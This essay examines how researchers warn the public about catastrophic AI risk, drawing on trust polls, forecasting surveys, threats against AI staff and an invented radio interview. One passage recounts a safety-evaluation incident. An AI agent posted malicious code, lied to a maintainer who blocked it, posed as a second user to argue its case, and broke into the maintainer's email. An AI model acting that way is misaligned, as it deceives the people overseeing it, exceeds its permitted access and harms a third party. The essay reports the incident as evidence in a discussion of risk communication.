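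None of this affects whether AI is dangerous. But in the experiment on attacks against named researchers, a financial interest reduced support for a scientist's claim almost four times as much as a reputation for sloppiness. People who want to discredit a speaker therefore have good reason to look for hidden backers before looking for errors.

### Criticism of the argument

Lambert's own criticism deserves more attention than the search for hidden backers. He thinks Coxon acted sincerely and that a substantial group of employees at the leading companies share Coxon's views, but he does not trust their judgement. In his experience, people at these companies, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their view of technical progress. He accepts one part of Coxon's credibility, his integrity, but questions another, his competence to forecast.

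The technical dispute is about recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems will help build better AI systems, which will in turn help build even better ones. Those who fear it reason that progress is already fast, that AI tools already contribute to it, and that some of those tools already outperform people in fields such as mathematics. They expect these trends together to soon produce AI that surpasses people in every relevant field and improves too fast for anyone to monitor.

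Lambert expects what he calls "lossy" self-improvement instead. People still have to decide which experiments to run and how to divide up scarce computing power, and AI agents can't remove all the delays this causes. Models may also be superhuman at pursuing a clear goal in mathematics or software and still lack the intuition and creativity that other kinds of research need. He grants that many insiders saw the potential of today's methods years before he did, but that does not make them right about the next ten years.

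This argument would not reassure everyone, because AI could become dangerous without improving itself at an explosive rate. Lambert takes AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological threats seriously. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, and complains that people use "existential risk" to mean very different things, though he credits Hubinger with at least being clear. Other critics focused on the mood. Willison (2026) linked to *The contagion of fear*, a reply to Coxon by the software engineer Bryan Cantrill.

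It is hard for viewers to know whom to believe, because the people who have seen the newest models are also the most immersed in the companies' culture, and outsiders haven't seen the models. More testing by independent organisations would help, which may be one reason METR became a target.

### Paul Christiano in Toronto

Two months after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano, one of the field's most respected researchers, gave a more urgent warning. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He saw meaningful risks even in the next six to twelve months. Hinton, speaking at the same event, said that superintelligence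 was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to control it.

Christiano supported his warning with an incident from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a task, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude had posted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent lied about what it had done. It then used a second identity, posing as an ordinary user of the software, to argue that the request was reasonable, and it broke into the maintainer's email. Field took her headline from the false identity. The incident had already happened, and an audience can picture a machine inventing a supporter much more easily than it can picture a takeover.

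It shows that a current model will deceive people to finish a task, but not that a takeover is likely within three years. Christiano's forecast depends on how capable such models become and how well people can supervise them. Field quoted nobody who disagreed with him. Researchers have worried for decades about false balance and may welcome such coverage, but her readers did not learn that many AI researchers would have disputed the three-year timeline.

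Reports often treat warnings like these as one message from worried experts, although they differ in nearly every detail.

| Who gave the warning | What might happen | How likely | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2023 statement | Human extinction | Not stated | Not stated |
| Coxon | AI "could kill us all", as a belief of the people building it | Not stated | End of the decade |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Above 10% | Within ten years |
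| Christiano | AI takeover | "High risk" | Within three years |

In an April 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and gave a separate figure of 20% for the chance that most humans would die within ten years of people building powerful AI. A takeover could leave most people alive, so he might be right about a takeover even if nobody dies. A listener can't tell whether "high risk" means 20% or 80%, though the phrase is easier to remember than a list of percentages.

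Christiano has sometimes faced opposition despite his reputation. In March 2024, when the US government was about to appoint him to a senior post at its new AI Safety Institute, VentureBeat reported that some unnamed staff at the parent agency were threatening to resign. They objected to his links with effective altruism, not to his research. He got the job. His Toronto lecture seems to have attracted far less hostility than Coxon's thread. A lecture about a technical problem gives opponents less to attack than a resignation that accuses two companies by name, and the lecture also seems to have reached far fewer people.

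### Threats against AI company staff

People who work for AI companies have faced threats too. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in its San Francisco offices to stay inside after learning that a man formerly involved with the protest group Stop AI might want to hurt them. The group said it was committed to nonviolence. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors said the man was carrying writings about the danger AI posed to humanity.

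Altman responded in a blog post that he had underestimated the power of words, and asked people to tone down their rhetoric. Others have since argued more directly that talk of extinction encourages violence, because someone who believes that a few hundred people are about to kill everyone may come to see attacking them as self-defence. With an audience as large as Coxon's, even one such person in ten million is a serious problem.

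But one attack isn't enough evidence to conclude that the warnings caused it. Millions of people had heard the same warnings by then and harmed nobody. Blaming the warnings would also mean blaming the companies' own leaders, since Altman and Amodei both signed the 2023 statement. If a danger is real, staying silent about it also harms people, and nobody argues that researchers should stop publishing risk estimates because climate scientists' opponents or nuclear plant operators have been threatened. An attack on an executive wouldn't reduce the risk either. His company and its rivals would carry on, and the public would probably associate safety research with violence.

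The tone of a warning may still make a difference, though no study appears to have tested this for AI. Coxon described his former colleagues as people who see the hazards and feel unable to stop, which makes them sound trapped and gives nobody a reason to hate them. The phrase "gambling with our lives" is harsher, and far more people will have read it than his explanation of the pressure behind it. Researchers who speak about extinction can at least condemn violence before anyone asks.

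### Attention, concern and trust

Americans were worried about AI well before Coxon resigned. In Pew surveys, the share who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, soon after Hinton left Google, found that 61% thought AI could threaten civilisation. But few Americans seem to have treated it as an urgent political question.

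Coxon's resignation appears to have changed that for a while. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research, a firm that works for Democrats, in which the importance people place on AI as an issue rose more in a week than in the whole previous year. Lawmakers called for regulation, and Altman and Elon Musk joined Amodei in supporting some way to pace development. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had endorsed the same idea in July. Amodei's essay and Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast, which came out on the same day as the Wall Street Journal story, must account for some of the rise, so the polling can't show how much was due to Coxon's posts.

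It is unclear whether people trusted Coxon. AI scientists already ranked far below scientists in general for trustworthiness in Annenberg's 2024 figures, but no poll appears to have asked about Coxon by name or repeated the Annenberg question just before and after his resignation. The reactions of public figures are a poor measure of trust, because Sanders already wanted AI regulation and Trump's administration already wanted to win the race with China, so each responded much as they would have to any similar warning. The view count is also a poor measure, because it includes people who shared the thread to mock it.

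## What carries over to interviews about catastrophic AI risk

Interviews work in much the same way whether the subject is a dam, a virus or an AI system. A reporter can leave out a condition the researcher stated, a headline can omit a date, and a researcher can agree on terms before the interview starts. The evidence on trust applies less well to catastrophic AI risk, because most of it concerns dangers that scientists have measured or modelled.

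### No past cases to check against

Alignment researchers have no past case in which people permanently lost control of an AI system. Dam engineers can look up how often old dams fail, epidemiologists in 2020 had earlier pandemics to learn from, and radiation specialists had Hiroshima and Chernobyl. Nuclear winter is the closest comparison, since nobody has seen one either, but its modellers could at least measure how much sunlight smoke absorbs. No equally settled theory describes how a machine more capable than its makers would behave.

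An AI researcher therefore can't point to a record of correct warnings about the danger itself, but she can build a record on nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The typical expert put the chance at 62%, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on past questions) at 70%, and the general public at 35%. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers questions that will have answers sooner, such as when a model will complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours.

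A good score on such questions would show that a researcher understands where the technology is going, but not that she is right about a catastrophe. A bad score could hurt her more than it should, just as Carl Sagan's mistaken prediction about the Kuwait oil fires gave critics an argument against nuclear winter.

### Probabilities that come from judgement

The engineer can show a reporter the calculation behind her 5% to 20%. A researcher who gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe is stating her own degree of belief, based on evidence that other people weigh differently. This is a legitimate use of probability, but listeners may assume the percentage comes from a measurement.

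Such figures also depend heavily on the question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They answered for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The typical answers were as follows.

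| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A reporter could correctly quote any of six figures from this one survey, ranging from 0.08% to 10%, a 125-fold difference. In September, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a higher figure than all six for a worse outcome, which he said had more than a 10% chance of happening within a decade.

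Specialists misstate these numbers too. In 2025 the same institute asked its panel what share of panelists would say, in 2030, that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the institute published as a 23% chance of rapid progress. These are different claims, because a panelist could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report after readers objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), its announcement of the panel.

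If a journalist asks several chatbots for a neutral figure, agreement among their answers probably adds little independent evidence, because the models learned from much of the same human writing. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that language models agree with each other far more than human experts do. Their typical estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 10%, and nine in ten of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%.

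### How far the experts disagree

In the most quoted survey, which Katja Grace led in 2023, 1,321 researchers answered a question about the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Either figure is a defensible summary, so a speaker should say whether she means the typical researcher or the average of all the answers.

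Some researchers object to the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the group that ran the survey, replies that four different wordings produced similar median answers, 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. This is a good answer to the charge that one odd phrase produced the result, but a weaker one to Dietterich, since all four wordings asked about extinction or something close to it. About one in seven of the 20,000 researchers invited took part, and those who declined for his reasons are missing from the results.

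The gap is wider between people who have already taken a side. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all specialists in the subject, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Averaging the two produces a figure that matches neither group's view, whether it is the ordinary average (about 10%) or the geometric average that some forecasters prefer for very small probabilities (about 1.5%).

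Experts also disagree about which dangers matter most. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from 24 areas of AI risk, the three that worried them most over the five years to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%. Concentration of power got 23.5%, and AI systems with dangerous capabilities got 21.6%.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the danger can arise at all. One expert quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) wrote that "the current approach does not lead to general AI at all", while another thought the biggest risk was that people would dismiss catastrophe as impossible. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) accepts that AI systems can already improve parts of their own learning machinery, but he sees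 no sign of a process that would keep improving itself without people directing it. He compares the problem to making a living cell from simple chemicals, where researchers can produce many of the parts but can't get them to sustain one another. He writes mostly about whether extremely capable systems will arrive soon, and much less about whether people could control them.

A climate scientist facing a lone dissenter could reply that 97% of her colleagues agreed with her, but an AI researcher has no similar consensus to cite. A news report that quotes one worried expert and one unworried one represents expert opinion on AI more fairly than it did on climate change, although it leaves out everyone in the middle. The AI researcher can still report some common ground, since optimists and pessimists in the 2026 survey both thought that faster progress raises the risk by leaving governments and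 society less time to adapt.

### Speakers who work for the companies they warn about

Many of the people who know most about the newest AI models work for the companies building them and are paid partly in shares, as if the dam engineer worked for the company building the dam. Audiences tend to distrust scientists who work for companies.

Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) describes a survey of 4,262 British adults in which 34% had high trust in scientists who work for private companies, compared with 54% for climate scientists. Times Higher Education's *Public losing trust in scientists, finds major UK poll* reports that 87% trusted university scientists to follow rules and regulations, but only 48% trusted those in private companies. Johnson's *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (2026) says that most American voters don't trust AI company leaders to make decisions in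 society's interest. None of these figures is about employees who criticise their own industry, and people may well treat such employees differently.

When a researcher owns shares in an AI company, viewers may suspect them of playing the danger down to protect the share price, or of playing it up because a product that could end the world sounds valuable. In the experiment with Dr Martinez's foot powder, a financial interest hurt his claim badly, but it gave him a reason to slant the claim in only one direction. Jacob Coxon dealt with the suspicion of exaggeration by leaving before his Anthropic shares vested. Most researchers won't do that, and the next best thing is probably to tell the reporter about their employer and their shares before anyone asks. No experiment seems to have tested how people react to a warning from someone inside the company concerned.

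### No equivalent of the climate panel

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to the climate panel's reports. It grew out of the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award, the Turing Award, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Some thirty countries have nominated experts to advise on it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second about a year later.

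Governments don't negotiate the wording of the International AI Safety Report, so it can appear far more often than a full climate assessment, but they can also ignore it more easily. It doesn't give an agreed probability of catastrophe. The first edition said that some experts consider a loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

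A researcher can cite the report to support what she says about current models and to show that the disagreement is real, but not to support her own 10% estimate of the risk of catastrophe. This may not matter much, since telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change moved their views only slightly.

### What Americans think of AI scientists

The public also trusts AI researchers less to begin with. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares how members of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel rated AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on thirteen statements. The surveys covered climate scientists in November 2023 and the other two groups in February 2024 and February 2025, with between 1,500 and 1,800 respondents each time. The table gives some of the latest averages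 on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is more favourable.

| | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all statements | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the poor overall rating mainly to a belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences, the item with the lowest score of all. But the gap in trustworthiness is just as large, so worry about side effects may not be the full explanation. AI scientists, like the other two groups, scored highest on competence. Ratings hardly changed between the two years, although many more people had used AI by the second.

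It is unclear what this means for someone who warns about AI. Most people who hear "AI scientists" probably think of the people who build it. A researcher who says the technology could have terrible unintended consequences agrees with the public's main complaint and might be trusted more for it, or she might be rated as poorly as everyone else in her field.

Encouragingly, political ideology explained only 2% of the variation in ratings of AI scientists in 2025, compared with 31% for climate scientists in 2023 (last row of the table). Dror Walter said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

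### Whether the party gap has stayed small

Nobody appears to have repeated these questions since Coxon resigned in September 2026 and politicians began taking sides. Polls on related questions suggest that worry about AI, at least, has become more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%.

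The change probably began before Coxon's thread. In an earlier YouGov poll, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were worried that some technology would end the human race. That question wasn't only about AI, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable.

Opinion of AI itself may even have improved in the weeks after the thread. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month before. Republicans viewed it more favourably than average. But Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll from the same month in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both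 parties.

Most Republicans and most Democrats still agree with researchers who call for a slower pace of AI development, but the audience for talk about the end of humanity now leans left. The experiments on party signals suggest that a researcher has good reason to avoid adding such signals herself, because she could lose conservative listeners who already agree with her about the pace.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

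Critics have long said that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called such talk "fearmongering" and asked people to focus on actual risks.

The best test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI's catastrophic risks, another about its present harms and the third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in subject but not in tone.

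The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms rose slightly. In the second, people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points out of 10. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. People considered present harms more likely than catastrophic ones regardless of what they had read.

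So a researcher needn't worry much that one interview about extinction will stop listeners caring about misinformation. The critics may still be right about institutions, because ministers, unlike survey respondents, have limited hours to divide among risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether warnings about extinction change what governments regulate or what funders pay for.

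### Whether warnings change minds

Warnings can make people more worried, at least for a short time. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him. The 89 people who answered both surveys estimated the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment if companies developed AI largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges.

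The mean estimate rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 respondents didn't change their answer. The median makes the change look larger because it moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 who had heard little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, whereas none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction and was already far more worried than AI researchers are. The study had no control group, and the speaker helped write it.

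In a pilot study, Noah Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four short texts about catastrophic AI risk. About 79% said the text had made them more concerned. This is weak evidence, because people who have just read a warning can guess what answer the researcher hopes for, and 20 of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives. The effects of the four texts, one of which relied on expert opinion, did not differ reliably.

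Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more than warnings about extinction. Coxon's thread, posted ten months later, was about extinction, and an unusually fast rise in the importance Americans gave to AI followed it. Even if they are right about the average message, their advice suits campaigners better than researchers. A researcher who mainly fears a loss of control, but talks about jobs because jobs poll better, is hiding the reason she came on the programme.

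None of these studies measured whether listeners trusted the person giving the warning, which a researcher deciding whether to speak most needs to know. The nearest evidence is the experiment by Vraga and colleagues, in which the fictional Dr Wilson was rated a third of a point lower when he described climate change instead of flu. Talking about AI could lower a speaker's rating by more than that, or not at all.

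### An invented interview

In an invented example, a radio presenter asks an alignment researcher at a university, "How likely is AI to wipe us out?" She thinks there is a 50% chance that by the end of 2030 somebody will build AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. If that happens, she thinks there is a 20% chance that people will permanently lose control of it within the following five years. She multiplies the two and gets 10%.

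Out of a hundred possible futures, her forecast has fifty in which the systems don't arrive by 2030, forty in which they arrive and people stay in control, and ten in which they arrive and people lose control. The 20% refers to those ten out of the fifty futures in which the systems exist, but a listener who hears only that number will apply it to all hundred and picture twenty disasters. Listeners can miss other parts of her forecast just as easily.

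| What the report says | What is missing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "20% chance of losing control of AI" | Only if the systems arrive by 2030 | Doubles her claim |
| "50% chance by 2030, says AI safety expert" | This is the chance that the systems arrive | Five times her claim, if people take it as the chance of disaster |
| "10% chance of losing control by 2030" | The five years after the systems arrive | Right size, wrong date |
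| "10% chance of human extinction" | She was talking about control | Gives her a forecast she never made |

Her 10% also leaves out systems that arrive after 2030. If the presenter asks about the whole century, she needs another number or has to admit she doesn't have one.

She could answer "ten percent", which is accurate and which nobody can shorten. In the experiments on uncertainty, people trusted a bare figure about as much as one with a range, so she might not lose any trust that day. But the presenter asked about being wiped out, and listeners will assume that she answered that question. They also won't know when it might happen, or that another researcher could say 1% without either of them having miscalculated.

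She could refuse by saying, "I'm not going to put a number on that." This would be a bad answer for her because she has a number, a reporter may find it in something she has written, and audiences trusted a politician less after a terse "no comment". It is the right answer for a researcher who has no estimate, provided she explains why she has none, for instance because nothing comparable has ever happened.

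A fuller answer takes about half a minute. "I worry about us losing control of it, which might or might not kill us. I'd say there's about a one in ten chance that somebody builds AI that's better than us at nearly everything by 2030, and that we lose control of it for good within five years after that. Nobody can calculate this, so it's my judgement, based partly on watching how today's models behave in safety tests. Plenty of AI researchers would put it lower, and some higher."

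She has left out the 50% and the 20% so that neither can be misquoted. A newspaper reporter with more time should get both, preferably in an email that shows how they multiply to 10%. If she has only ten seconds on air, she can say, "I think there's about a one in ten chance that we build it by 2030 and then lose control of it. Plenty of researchers would give a lower number."

Some of these choices have experiments behind them, though none of the experiments was about AI. The others are common sense.

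| Choice | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Naming the event (loss of control) | Judgement. Forecasts of different events are easy to confuse |
| Giving the date | Judgement, plus arithmetic: without a period, a probability has no clear meaning |
| Putting the condition inside the same sentence as the number | Judgement, from the way editors shorten quotes |
| Giving one overall figure and keeping the 20% for print | Judgement. Nobody has tested it |
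| Using a number instead of "a real risk" | Some evidence: vague hedges reduced trust more than numerical ranges did, but for things people can measure |
| Saying that it is her own judgement | Weak evidence: admitting that something is unknown raised credibility very slightly |
| Mentioning that others disagree | Some evidence: disagreement makes a claim seem less certain more often than it makes the speaker seem less credible |

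The presenter may then ask the researcher what governments should do. The experiments on advocacy suggest that the researcher can answer without losing much trust if she says she is now giving an opinion and avoids party politics.

Researchers could run a cheap experiment using a version of this interview. They could play the three answers to randomly chosen listeners, ask how much they trusted the speaker, and then ask them to write down what she had said would happen, how likely it was, and by when.
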